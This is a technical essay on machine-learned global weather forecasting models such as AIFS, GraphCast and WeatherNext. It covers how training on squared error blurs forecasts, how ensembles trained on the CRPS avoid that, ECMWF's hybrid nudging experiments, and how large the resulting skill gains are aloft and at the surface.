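Suppose a storm will bring an extra 10 m/s of wind to one of two neighbouring towns, A or B, and the starting analysis makes both equally likely. A forecast that puts the storm over A is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 10 m/s at both towns, because it predicts a storm at A that doesn't arrive and misses the one at B. Forecasters call this the double penalty. The forecast's squared errors add up to 0 when it is right and 200 when it is wrong, for an average of 100. A forecast of no storm is always wrong by 10 at one town, so it also scores 100. A forecast of 5 m/s of extra wind at both towns is always wrong by 5 at each, so its squared errors add up to only 50.

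The forecast with the best score therefore describes weather that won't occur. In general, squared error is lowest for the average of everything that could happen given the starting state, and averaging many sharp maps produces a blurred one. Training on squared error pushes a model towards that average, more strongly at longer range, where more outcomes are possible.

A simple case shows how much this can improve a score. Let the forecast and observed anomalies (departures from normal) each have a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. The mean square error is

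1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.40.

Multiplying every forecast anomaly by a factor k changes the mean square error to k² + 1 − 1.6k, which is lowest at k = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. The RMSE falls by 5%, from 0.63 to 0.60, although the forecast contains no new information. With errors growing by 20% per day, this would look like a gain of six hours of lead time. If the correlation is only 0.5, as it might be several days later, the best factor is 0.5 and the RMSE falls by 13%.

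Uniform damping leaves the anomaly correlation unchanged, as in the earlier four-point example, so ECMWF's traditional headline score is safe from it. But squared error does not damp everything equally. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical analysis of learned weather models, gives the cost of putting a wave-shaped feature in the wrong place. For amplitude A, wavelength L and a position error of d, it amounts to

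MSE = A² [1 − cos(2πd / L)].

For waves of equal amplitude, a 50 km position error produces more than a thousand times as much mean squared error when the wavelength is 200 km as when it is 8,000 km. Leaving out a wave of amplitude A produces a mean squared error of A²/2. A forecast therefore scores better if it omits a wave than if it misplaces it by more than a sixth of a wavelength.

A model can keep a wave, drop it or weaken it. The table shows the wave strength that minimizes squared error if position errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 200 km.

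| Wavelength | Best strength for the forecast wave | Resulting cut in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 km | 99% | 0.3% |
| 4,000 km | 95% | 1% |
| 2,000 km | 82% | 5% |
| 1,000 km | 45% | 15% |
| 500 km | 4% | 28% |

The largest waves keep almost all their strength, and the smallest almost disappear. This selective damping raises the anomaly correlation. In the earlier case with a correlation of 0.8, suppose that 5% of the variance in both forecast and observations belongs to small features whose positions the forecast gets completely wrong. Removing those features from the forecast raises the correlation to 0.82 and lowers the RMSE by 6%, which would look like six to eight hours of extra lead time. The 5% is an assumption, and it is probably high for 500 hPa height, which is a smooth field. Wind and humidity have more of their variance at small scales.

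### Blurring in the first learned models

Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF raised the problem early, in *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023). He measured how much energy forecasts from Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned model, contained at each wavelength. Small features had less energy than in the ERA5 analyses used to train the model or in IFS forecasts, and the shortfall grew with lead time. Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather, and probably the other learned models of the time, could not serve as general-purpose simulators of the atmosphere. All of these models were trained to minimize squared or absolute error.

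The models could still have learned some physics. Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather on artificial starting states in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023). In one test they lowered the 500 hPa surface in one area but left the wind and temperature unchanged, a combination that hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. In the real atmosphere, air would start to flow into the dip, and the Earth's rotation would turn it to blow along the height contours. The model's wind did this within about six hours, in line with the rotation rate at that latitude. Pangu-Weather had never trained on such a state, so it could not have copied the response from a similar past case.

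The same model can move large weather systems in a physically sensible way and still lose the fine detail inside them. Training to minimize squared error would be expected to cause that loss.

AIFS Single has the same weakness in a milder form. Lang and colleagues show maps of its wind forecasts that are detailed at 12 hours but look washed out by day 10. ECMWF measures this smoothing with forecast activity, the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies. The activity of AIFS was somewhat lower than that of the IFS, similar to that of GraphCast, and well above that of the IFS ensemble average. Version 2 is less smooth than version 1 in some respects, but according to Clare and colleagues, its greater realism did not directly improve its scores.

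### Ensembles trained on the CRPS

The loss function causes the blurring, so a different one can remove it. AIFS ENS and Google's WeatherNext 2 and 3 are trained on the CRPS, a loss function that compares a whole ensemble with the outcome.

To keep training affordable, the developers of AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2 used ensembles of only two members for their full-resolution models. With members x₁ and x₂ and outcome y, a version of the score that corrects for the small number of members is

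fair CRPS = ½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|.

The first term is smaller when members are closer to the outcome, and the second lowers the score when they differ from each other. In the storm example, a blurred model gives 5 m/s at town A in both members. The outcome is either 0 or 10, so the first term is 5, the second is 0, and the score is 5. A sharp model gives each member either the full storm or no storm at A, with equal chances. When the members differ, the two terms cancel and the score is 0. When they agree, the score is 0 if they are right and 10 if they are wrong. The sharp model's average score is 2.5, so blurring doubles the CRPS even though it halved the squared error.

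If one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, the terms of the fair score cancel whatever the other member forecasts, so training doesn't constrain that other member. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which lacks the correction.

An ensemble model also needs a source of variation between members, since the same network with the same input always produces the same output. AIFS ENS draws new random numbers for every member at every six-hour step and feeds them into each layer of the processor. Training determines how these numbers affect the forecast. In daily use, the members also start from the slightly different analyses that ECMWF prepares for the IFS ensemble.

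Google's method is similar. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four separate networks, first on ERA5 and then on operational analyses, and used each to produce an equal share of the ensemble. The spread between networks represents uncertainty about the model itself. Within each network, a set of just 32 random numbers produces all the variation between members in a given step, and the same set is used everywhere on the globe.

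That restriction helps because the CRPS, as these models use it, scores each place separately. In the storm example, one ensemble could have the storm at A in one member and at B in the other. Another ensemble could have storms at both towns in one member and none in the other. Each town's score is the same for both ensembles, although only the first is realistic. When the same few random numbers affect the whole globe, the model has little freedom to vary neighbouring places independently. Alet and colleagues found that their ensembles reproduced the relationships between places well, even though the loss function didn't directly reward this.

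Some of this weakness remains. *WeatherNext 3* reports faint hexagonal patterns in single ensemble members, especially in rain, that follow the mesh inside the network. A member's temperature forecasts for weather stations can also be slightly too warm or too cold over the whole globe, by an amount that changes abruptly every six hours. The paper explains that a model can do well on a score computed point by point without correctly representing how places vary together. Medians and probabilities computed from the whole ensemble are mostly free of these flaws, so the flaws matter mainly to users who need realistic individual scenarios, for example to drive a flood model.

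AIFS ENS had a different problem with fine detail. The model forecasts by adding a change to the previous state, so to move a small feature it has to add it in the new place and cancel it exactly in the old one. Small errors in this left traces that accumulated over many steps, until the height contours became wiggly. In the first version, ECMWF smoothed the previous state before adding the change, so that the network had to produce all fine detail from scratch at each step. Version 2 instead uses a loss that compares forecast and analysis at several spatial scales.

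Another way to train an ensemble is diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and refines it into a weather map over many passes. Google's earlier GenCast worked this way. ECMWF also built a diffusion version of AIFS, but chose to train with the CRPS because that gave more accurate forecasts in its tests and needs only one pass through the network for each forecast step.

CRPS training reduced blurring, as intended. Lang and colleagues compared the energy at each wavelength in the two kinds of AIFS. Small features lost energy steadily as the forecast went on in the version trained on squared error, but not in the members of the CRPS version. The CRPS version still could not show the finest features of the 9 km IFS because its grid was 31 km.

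### How much of the lead survives without smoothing

It was reasonable to suspect that smoothing explained the lead of AIFS Single. Haiden and colleagues found that the 500 hPa scores of AIFS Single and GraphCast fell between those of the IFS single forecast and the smoother IFS ensemble average. Their activity falls in the same order, as one would expect if smoothness explained all of the differences in score. The effect of smoothing could also be large enough to explain the lead, since averaging alone extends the IFS ensemble's skill by about two days, and AIFS Single leads by less than a day outside the tropics.

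The same pattern would appear if AIFS Single made better forecasts than the IFS and happened to be smoother. The small drop in activity doesn't show how much smoothing contributed, because in the calculation above, removing the unpredictable small features lowered activity by only 2.5% but added six to eight hours of forecast skill.

Smoothing can't explain why AIFS ENS beats the IFS ensemble on most upper-air scores, because AIFS ENS members do not lose detail and the CRPS does not reward blurring. Smoothing may still contribute to the lead of AIFS Single, a different model with a different loss function. One sign of this is that a single AIFS ENS member usually scores worse than AIFS Single, and even worse than the unperturbed IFS forecast. But some of that difference comes from the disturbances deliberately added to each member's starting state and the random numbers used at each step,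 so it does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

*Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) called for ways to account for smoothing, or exclude it, when scoring learned models. An experiment at ECMWF comes close to doing this by passing the large-scale part of a learned forecast to the IFS, which generates the detail. If the learned model scored better only because its forecasts lacked detail, the combination would score no better than the ordinary IFS.

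Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, describe the experiment. They first ran a learned forecast and then a 9 km IFS forecast from the same analysis, with one extra term in its equations:

∂X/∂t = (usual IFS terms) − (1/τ) (X_IFS − X_AIFS).

X stands for temperature (with a small adjustment for humidity) and for vorticity, the local rotation of the wind. The extra term pulls the IFS towards the learned forecast, a technique called nudging. The time scale τ is 12 hours, so the term acting alone would shrink the initial difference to about a third in that time.

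The IFS represents these fields as sums of waves, which let the experimenters nudge only the waves longer than about 2,000 km and leave the shorter ones to the IFS. They phased the nudging in over the first half-day because the IFS alone does better at the very start. They applied it only in the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 km of the atmosphere, because AIFS Single was weaker above that.

The learned model was a special version of AIFS Single that forecast all 137 IFS levels instead of 13 pressure surfaces, but on a coarse grid of about 120 km. Training it with rollout to 72 hours, as for the operational model, damped even some waves longer than 2,000 km, so the team stopped at 36 hours. The damping also supports the explanation of blurring given above, because training on longer forecasts means averaging over more uncertainty.

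The test covered 644 ten-day forecasts that started between June 2024 and February 2026, after the learned model's training data ended. At day 10, the hybrid had almost the same energy as the ordinary IFS at every wavelength, while the operational AIFS Single had lost energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km. The hybrid's forecasts nevertheless gained 12 to 18 hours of lead time outside the tropics and up to 1.5 days within them.

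| | Outside the tropics | In the tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid's gain over the ordinary IFS | up to 12–18 hours | up to about 1.5 days |
| Further lead of AIFS Single over the hybrid | marginal | about 1 day |

Outside the tropics, then, nearly all of AIFS Single's lead remains when the IFS supplies the small-scale detail. Smoothing might account for the small part that is lost. Its effect could be slightly larger than that, because AIFS Single's lower resolution would tend to worsen its scores, but there is no sign that smoothing is the main source of the lead.

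The hybrid also produced fewer failed forecasts, defined as six-day forecasts of 500 hPa height whose anomaly correlation fell below 40%. The ordinary IFS had 32 of them across Europe, North America and East Asia, and the hybrid had 17. These are small numbers, especially for any one region, but the count fell in all three. The hybrid also gained 6 to 12 hours in forecasts of two-metre temperature and ten-metre wind over the northern hemisphere, judged against weather stations, although the nudging did not act directly on either.

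Nudging increased the computation needed for the IFS run by 13%. Most of the increase came from converting the correction from waves to grid points at every time step, which is necessary because the height of the top of the troposphere varies from place to place. With a fixed upper limit, the increase would be about 2.5%, but the nudging would have to stop lower down and would miss part of the tropical atmosphere where it helps most.

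Both forecasts in the experiment start from the same analysis, so the hybrid's gain must come from the learned model's better prediction of how large weather systems develop, not from better observations or a better starting state. Husain and colleagues at Canada's weather service found this before ECMWF did. In 2024 they nudged their own physics-based model towards GraphCast and gained up to 34 hours of forecast skill.

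The tropical results are harder to interpret, because AIFS Single's one-day lead over the hybrid there could come from smoothing, from real skill at scales below 2,000 km, or from both. A companion experiment helps to separate these explanations. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) nudged each of 50 IFS ensemble members towards a matching member of a CRPS-trained AIFS, with forecasts every day from October 2025 to May 2026. This hybrid gained about half a day outside the tropics and up to two days within them. The learned members were not blurred, and the hybrid's wind features were only 1–2% weaker than those of the ordinary IFS ensemble. Even in the 0.8-correlation example, where damping does improve the score, a 2% loss would gain only about an hour.

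AIFS ENS also beat its hybrid in the tropics, although its members do not blur the way AIFS Single does, so smoothing alone cannot explain the learned models' remaining lead there. Scoring large and small scales separately would show how much of AIFS Single's extra day is real skill, but neither experiment did this.

The ensemble team also tried nudging smaller waves toward the learned forecast, using a coarser version of the IFS. Lowering the minimum wavelength from 2,000 km to about 1,000 km improved upper-air scores by only another 1–2%, and lowering it to about 500 km brought no further improvement. In these tests, most of the IFS's gain from the learned forecast came from the largest waves, which training on squared error blurs least. A learned model with a grid finer than 120 km might help more at the smaller scales.

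## How large the gain is on upper-air scores

In ECMWF's evaluation of September 2025, Haiden and colleagues compared learned and physics-based models by the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height drops to 86% in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The learned models stayed above that level for about one-third of a day longer than the IFS. The IFS led by a similar margin over the physics-based models of eight other centres, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

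The learned models on the chart were AIFS Single, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Pangu-Weather. AIFS Single and GraphCast had almost the same skill, and ECMWF's advisory committee, whose assessment Haiden and Chevallier reprint, noted that several other learned models perform about as well as AIFS. Different groups built these models with different network designs, so the gain does not depend on one design. But by 2025, five-day forecasts from Pangu-Weather, the oldest of the four, were slightly less skilful than those of the IFS, which had kept improving while Pangu-Weather stayed the same.

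A lead of one-third of a day, or eight hours, corresponds to a fairly small difference in error. At a correlation of 86%, the error-growth curve used earlier gives a growth rate g of about 0.19 per day, so the learned models' RMSE would be about 6% lower than that of the IFS. When the IFS's correlation has dropped to 86%, theirs would still be about 87.6%. The same 6% reduction gives a longer lead at longer range, where errors grow more slowly. At g = 0.1 per day, the lead would be 15 hours, which helps to explain how the hybrid IFS could gain up to 12 to 18 hours from a learned model.

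Haiden and Chevallier put the typical reduction in medium-range error at 5–15% for upper-air and surface variables together. By comparison, in the 2025 evaluation, upper-air errors from ECMWF's 4.4 km version of the IFS were only starting to fall below those of the usual 9 km version.

### What the shared analysis isolates

ECMWF starts all the learned models it runs from its own analysis, which also starts the IFS. Forecast errors come from errors in the starting state, which grow, and from the model itself. When the IFS beats the American model, the cause could be a better analysis, a better model, or both. But AIFS Single and the IFS start with the same observations and errors, so any advantage AIFS Single has must arise during the forecast run.

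ECMWF's lead of one-third of a day over other centres comes from its whole forecasting chain, including how it selects and assimilates observations. The learned models gained another third of a day by replacing only one stage of that chain. To gain the same eight hours in the IFS by improving only the starting state, ECMWF would have had to reduce the errors in that state by at least 14%, if small errors double every day and a half, as Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated.

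Even with a shared analysis, the comparison is not perfectly neutral, because ECMWF also uses its analysis as the truth when it scores the forecasts. Each analysis is partly a short IFS forecast, so it shares some of the IFS's errors, which improves the IFS's scores in the first day or two. The learned models also benefit, because they trained on ECMWF's analyses and reanalyses and so learned to reproduce any systematic errors in them. Neither effect is likely to matter much for 500 hPa height in the medium range, where most of the forecast error comes from the growth of small errors.

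Magnusson looked for when in the forecast AIFS Single becomes more accurate than the IFS. One test compared pairs of forecasts that started 12 hours apart but were for the same moment. The two forecasts differ slightly at first, much as if one had a small error in its starting state, and the difference then grows. Between 24 and 48 hours, this difference grew more slowly in AIFS than in the IFS. In a comparison covering about two years, the actual forecast error also grew more slowly in AIFS.

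The slower growth seems to be linked to rain. When water vapour condenses in a storm, it releases heat, which can alter the large-scale flow downstream. A model that misplaces the rain also misplaces the heating, and the resulting error can spread to larger scales. Magnusson suggests two possible reasons why AIFS is less affected. It may treat the heating more smoothly and so avoid the double penalty for misplacing it, or it may have smaller systematic errors in these situations. His evidence does not settle which is right.

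Under the first explanation, a model would smooth an unpredictable source of heat early in the forecast, which can improve its prediction of the large-scale pattern several days later. This smoothing differs from the damping of finished maps discussed above. By one measure of activity at day 6, AIFS's 500 hPa maps varied by 120 m, compared with 121 m for the IFS, 110 m for the IFS ensemble average and 124 m for the analyses. AIFS had therefore lost very little of its large-scale variation, although its successive forecasts agreed with each other more closely.

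Users see this agreement as fewer sudden changes from one forecast to the next. According to Haiden, AIFS Single's forecasts of 850 hPa temperature were about 20% less jumpy than those of the IFS in the winter of 2025/26. Up to day 5 they were almost as steady as the IFS ensemble average. A steady forecast is not necessarily accurate, since one that always gave the normal temperature would never jump. But in this case the steadier forecasts were also better, as Magnusson found fewer large errors in AIFS's six-day forecasts for Europe.

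### Ensemble results

The ensemble comparison at ECMWF has the same design. The 50 members and control forecast of AIFS ENS start from the IFS ensemble's analyses, so the two systems share both the starting state and the uncertainty about it.

The September evaluation covered only the first two months of AIFS ENS in operation, July and August 2025, with about 124 forecasts. Haiden and colleagues found that AIFS ENS forecast 850 hPa temperature substantially better than the IFS ensemble in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. In June 2026, Haiden put the reduction in CRPS at up to 10% when forecasts were compared with analyses.

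That figure is the largest gain at any lead time. In the short range, AIFS ENS did not improve on the IFS ensemble for this variable, and its advantage appeared later in the forecast. This would be expected, since the two systems start from the same state and differ only in how they develop it. The IFS ensemble in this comparison already included Cycle 49r1, the unusually large upgrade of November 2024, so the gain is in addition to the gain from that upgrade.

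The other main evidence comes from Google, which ran two tests of its latest model. *WeatherNext 3* first compares the model with the IFS ensemble on two forecasts a day throughout 2024, or 732 start times. Google trained the version tested here only on data up to the end of 2023. WeatherNext 3 beat the IFS ensemble by more than it beat its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, but the paper does not summarise the upper-air lead over the IFS as a percentage. For all but the last seven weeks of 2024, the IFS ensemble was a version from before Cycle 49r1, so the same test against today's IFS would probably show a smaller lead.

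The second test compared the operational versions of WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2 from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS for every upper-air variable, by about 10% on average in the first week. The test had 84 start times, but forecasts that start 12 hours apart mostly cover the same weather, so there were far fewer independent cases. Google warns against reading much into the smaller differences. Six weeks are enough to show that WeatherNext 3 was ahead that summer, but not to reliably distinguish an 8% lead from a 12% one, or to show how the models compare in a northern winter.

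Google scored the two models against different reference analyses. For WeatherNext 3, it used the starting field of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, converted directly to a 0.25° grid. For AIFS ENS, it used the starting field of the AIFS control forecast, which comes from the same raw data but passes through AIFS's coarser grid first. This choice was reasonable, because scoring AIFS ENS against WeatherNext 3's reference would have counted differences in interpolation as forecast errors. However, the paper says that the differences between the two references affect scores meaningfully. If anything, the choice probably helped AIFS ENS, because a smoother reference is usually easier to match.

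Ensemble size made little difference to the lead. Google used the ordinary CRPS, which penalises small ensembles slightly. For a well-calibrated ensemble of M members, the score is higher than that of an infinitely large one by a fraction of about 1/M. This penalty is 1.6% for WeatherNext 3, with 64 members, and 2.0% for AIFS ENS, with 51, so the difference explains less than half a percentage point of the lead.

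More importantly, the models did not have the same information. Besides the analysis, WeatherNext 3 takes in hourly satellite images from up to five hours after the analysis time. This helps users, because the analysis takes hours to produce and newer images are available by the time the forecast runs. But unlike ECMWF's comparisons, Google's test does not isolate the forecast step. A 10% lead amounts to about 8 hours at g = 0.3, a plausible rate for the first week, and 13 hours at g = 0.2. Even a complete new analysis made five hours later would gain only about five hours, so the images are unlikely to explain the whole lead.

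If AIFS ENS has 10% less error than the current IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext 3 has 10% less than AIFS ENS, then WeatherNext 3 would have roughly 19% less error than the IFS ensemble (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19), a gain of 17 to 25 hours. The 19% is probably too high as an average, because AIFS ENS's 10% lead over the IFS ensemble is a maximum for one variable. The two comparisons also cover different periods and different versions of AIFS ENS.

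### The first claims, and gains at other centres

The first papers on learned models reported gains of similar size or larger. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported that Pangu-Weather typically gained 10 to 15 hours over the IFS. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast's errors in 500 hPa height were about 7–14% lower than those of the IFS, equivalent to a gain of 9 to 18 hours at g = 0.2.

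The largest claimed gain was for FuXi, a model from Fudan University. *FuXi* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model's forecasts of 500 hPa height stayed above a correlation of 60% for 10.5 days, compared with 9.25 days for the IFS single forecast. Part of this 1.25-day gain comes from the low threshold. At a correlation of 60%, g is about 0.13, so the gain corresponds to a 15% cut in error. The same cut would add just under a day at the 80% threshold.

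Smoothing probably contributed to FuXi's gain as well. FuXi uses three networks in turn, each tuned for a different five-day stretch of the forecast, and tuning for longer lead times encourages blurring. A fair test at that range would therefore compare FuXi with the IFS ensemble average, which also stays above 60% for longer than a single forecast does.

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that GenCast, Google's diffusion ensemble, beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. This shows that the advantage was widespread, but not how large it was. A model that was 1% better everywhere would win every comparison and gain only about an hour of lead time.

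These early tests used past years, mainly 2018 and 2019, and started the learned models from ERA5, which is not available in time for a real forecast. They show what the models could do in principle, but ECMWF's later comparisons are better evidence of the gain in daily use. The early tests also compared the models with the IFS of the time. Pangu-Weather was tested on 2018, and its lead of 10 to 15 hours was equal to four to six years of progress at the old rate, so it is not surprising that the IFS had caught up by 2025.

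Other centres have reported larger gains than ECMWF. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US weather service, put learned global models into operation in December 2025. It said that in early results its learned ensemble, AIGEFS, extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over its physics-based ensemble, GEFS. At one day per decade, that would be 7.5 to 10 years of progress.

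NOAA's gain is relative to its own physics-based system, and ECMWF's IFS is ahead of other centres' models, so NOAA's learned models are not necessarily better than ECMWF's. NOAA developed its single-forecast model from GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5, a dataset produced with ECMWF's model and assimilation system. Part of NOAA's gain therefore probably comes from catching up with ECMWF. The same may be true in Canada, where nudging the national model towards GraphCast gained up to 34 hours, about twice what ECMWF gained outside the tropics with its hybrid.

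### Converting the gain into years

At one day per decade, physics-based forecasts gained 0.1 days a year. AIFS Single's lead of one-third of a day is therefore worth

0.33 / 0.1 = 3.3 years

of past progress. Other scores give larger values. In his 2026 presentation, Haiden shows AIFS's error in five-day forecasts of 850 hPa temperature as about 10% below that of the IFS. The IFS had itself cut this error by 40% since 1985. If the error fell by the same percentage each year for forty years, the number of years n needed for a 10% cut satisfies

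0.6^(n/40) = 0.9,

which gives n = 8.2. Measured by temperature, the learned model is about eight years ahead, compared with three for height.

The temperature figure is higher for two reasons, which contribute about equally. First, AIFS improved temperature forecasts more than height forecasts. Its 10% cut in temperature error is worth about half a day at g = 0.2, which is 1.6 times the one-third of a day it gained in height. Second, past progress was slower for temperature, at about 0.64 days per decade, so each day gained represents 1.6 times as many years as at one day per decade. Multiplying the 3.3 years for height by 1.6 twice gives a little over eight years.

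| Comparison | Reported gain | Approximate lead time | Years at one day per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned models over the IFS, 500 hPa height | one-third of a day | 8 hours | 3 |
| AIFS over the IFS, 850 hPa temperature at day 5 | 10% less error | 13 hours | 5 (8 at this variable's own rate) |
| AIFS ENS over the IFS ensemble, 850 hPa temperature | up to 10% lower CRPS | up to 8–13 hours | up to 3–5 |
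| WeatherNext 3 over AIFS ENS v2, upper air in week one | about 10% lower CRPS | 8–13 hours | 3–5 |
| Pangu-Weather over the IFS, 2018 | 10–15 hours | 10–15 hours | 4–6 |
| GraphCast over the IFS, 500 hPa height, 2018 | 7–14% less error | 9–18 hours | 4–8 |
| FuXi over the IFS, 500 hPa height at the 60% threshold | 1.25 days | 30 hours | 12–13 |
| NOAA's learned ensemble over its physics-based one | 18–24 hours | 18–24 hours | 7–10 |

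The eight-year figure compares one percentage with another, so it does not depend on g, but it assumes steady progress since 1985. If the error has fallen more slowly in recent years, AIFS is more than eight years ahead at the recent pace. The same is true of height, because the traditional headline score for single forecasts shows no clear recent improvement.

Smoothing may explain some of the temperature gain, since AIFS Single's training favours smoother forecasts and temperature has more fine detail than height. However, AIFS ENS shows a similar percentage gain on a score that does not reward smoothing. If part of the 10% came from smaller systematic errors, the half-day figure overstates the gain in predictability.

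The one-day-per-decade trend describes 500 hPa height, so three years is the better estimate of the gain against that trend. For temperature at 850 hPa, eight years is the better estimate of how long ECMWF would have needed to make the same improvement at its past pace. Multiplying the 10% cut in temperature error by the height trend gives about five years, but this mixes two variables that improved at different rates.

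By either measure, the jump is larger than an ordinary upgrade. Even Cycle 49r1 gained only about four hours, if it reduced ensemble errors by 3%. AIFS Single's lead in height is about twice as long, and AIFS ENS's best result for temperature is about three times that 3% reduction. The learned models therefore pass the test for a level shift on upper-air scores, with a gain equal to several years of past progress.

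## What has improved in temperature, wind and rain at the ground

Most people use weather forecasts for temperature, wind and rain at the ground, not for the height of the 500 hPa surface. ECMWF's learned models clearly beat the IFS in temperature and rain, by about the same margin, but the result for wind depends on the version and the score. Much of the gain at the ground comes from correcting systematic errors. Forecasters could already correct many of these with post-processing, so the gain over the finished forecasts people receive may be smaller than the gain in the scores.

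### Why scores at the ground rise more slowly

ECMWF checks upper-air forecasts mainly against an analysis and ground forecasts mainly against weather stations. Haiden and colleagues give this as one reason near-surface forecasts have improved less than upper-air ones. Station scores include representativeness error, the mismatch between a single thermometer and a grid cell. Haiden says this mismatch dominates the error early in the forecast.

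ECMWF reduces the mismatch by adjusting for height. It assumes that temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre, so for a station 400 m below the model's ground it adds 2.6 °C to the forecast. This works on average, but cold air can collect in a valley on a still winter night, and the adjustment then makes the forecast worse.

Better models do not remove the mismatch, so it reduces their measured improvement. The IFS's error in two-metre temperature fell by 25% in thirty years, or about 1% a year. At the long-run rate for 850 hPa, it would have fallen by 32%. If the mismatch and other constant errors made up just under a fifth of the squared error at the start, they would explain the whole difference.

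Scoring against an analysis avoids the mismatch but can favour the IFS in the first days of the forecast, as it can in the upper air. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, AIFS ENS can look worse than the IFS ensemble in those first days when scored against an analysis, but not when ECMWF scores both against weather stations and radiosondes.

The choice of analysis can reverse a result, as ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* shows for two-metre temperature. When ECMWF started and scored version 2 of AIFS Single with the new analysis and version 1.1 with the old one, version 2 seemed worse in places. Version 2 did better than version 1.1 when both used the new analysis.

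Station scores are closer to what users experience. Their main weakness is uneven coverage, because stations are dense in Europe and North America but sparse in much of the rest of the world.

### Temperature

According to Haiden, AIFS improves on the IFS by 10–15% in two-metre temperature. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, had a CRPS up to 15% lower at stations and was ahead at all lead times. When the ensemble entered service, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% for surface temperature.

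The calculation used for 850 hPa temperature also works here. For a 10% cut, it becomes

0.75^(n/30) = 0.90,

which gives n = 11. For a 15% cut, n is 17. By this measure, the jump at the ground is larger than the eight years for temperature at 850 hPa or the three years for 500 hPa height.

This gain does not necessarily mean that forecasters can predict the weather further ahead by a similar amount. In the short range, AIFS ENS predicted temperature better than the IFS ensemble at two metres but not at 850 hPa, so this part of its advantage did not come from a better forecast of the air above. It probably came from the training data. ERA5's two-metre temperatures come from a separate land analysis that uses station readings, even where these disagree with the air just above in the ERA5 model. AIFS learned to reproduce those temperatures, so its forecasts in effect include some post-processing.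 ECMWF says they are often much more accurate than IFS forecasts in situations where the station readings and the model disagree.

Haiden mapped the differences between AIFS and the IFS at stations in winter and concluded that smaller bias explained only part of the improvement. According to Haiden and Chevallier, ECMWF's advisers noted that AIFS was better in stable winter weather, when cold air settles near the ground and physics-based models often do badly. AIFS reduced these errors in northern Scandinavia, but they remained large.

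The IFS is also a weaker baseline at the ground than in the upper air. Germany's weather service, DWD, makes better ensemble forecasts of two-metre temperature than the IFS up to day 4. Haiden attributes most of DWD's lead to adaptive parameter tuning, which adjusts uncertain settings in the physics-based model to reduce its errors. ECMWF has tested this tuning in the IFS, including on a setting that controls how easily trees lose water through their leaves. The tuning improved the IFS substantially, by about 10% for the ensemble, and ECMWF plans to introduce it in 2027.

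Physics-based forecasts of surface temperature can improve quickly when a centre concentrates on them. Cycle 49r1, the large IFS upgrade of November 2024, lowered the ensemble's CRPS for two-metre temperature in the northern winter by 11% at day 1, though by only 2% at day 10. The estimate of 11 to 17 years is based on the IFS's average past pace, and targeted work might have taken much less time.

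The gain is smaller when measured by large errors. In the IFS ensemble, the share of five-day forecasts with a large temperature error fell from 7% to 3% in twenty years, a relative decline of about 4% a year. In winter, outside the tropics, AIFS ENS typically had 10–20% fewer large errors than the IFS ensemble, and at times 50% fewer. The typical reduction equals two and a half to five years of progress at that rate. In Europe, AIFS ENS was not always better, but it greatly reduced some of the worst peaks in large errors.

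| Measure of two-metre temperature | AIFS's gain over the IFS | Years of past IFS progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10–15% | 11–17 |
| Large errors in the ensemble, winter | typically 10–20% fewer | 2.5–5 |

The comparison suggests that AIFS has improved ordinary forecasts more than the worst ones, but it is rough because the twenty-year record covers all seasons and part of the decline came from better ensemble spread. Cycle 49r1 alone reduced the number of large errors in the northern hemisphere by about 10%.

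AIFS is most clearly weak in the mountains, where Haiden found its five-day temperature forecasts for stations worse than those of the IFS. Its coarser grid is a likely reason, since each AIFS cell covers about twelve times the area of an IFS cell and can average a valley together with the peaks around it. The advisers also found that AIFS improved wind forecasts more over flatter ground.

Users also notice when a forecast keeps changing. Haiden's measure of jumpiness adds up the changes between successive forecasts for the same day, ending with the analysis, and compares the total with the difference between the first forecast and the analysis. Suppose forecasts for Saturday, issued four, three, two and one days ahead, are 4, 7, 5 and 8 °C, and the analysis gives 6 °C. The changes add up to 10 degrees, although the first forecast differs from the analysis by only 2 degrees. The two figures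 would be equal if the forecasts had moved steadily from 4 to 6 °C.

AIFS Single's 20% reduction in jumpiness is for temperature 1.5 km up, so the benefit at the ground could differ. The two models were very similar up to day 3, so the steadier forecasts help mainly with plans more than three days ahead.

### Building the correction into the model

AIFS learned from station readings only indirectly, through the analysis, but Google's WeatherNext 3 also trains on them directly. After its main network computes the weather, an extra output stage predicts temperature and humidity at any chosen point, using the point's exact height and whether it is on land or at sea. The readings used in this direct training came from about 5,000 airport stations, about 15,000 stations in denser regional networks, and ships and buoys.

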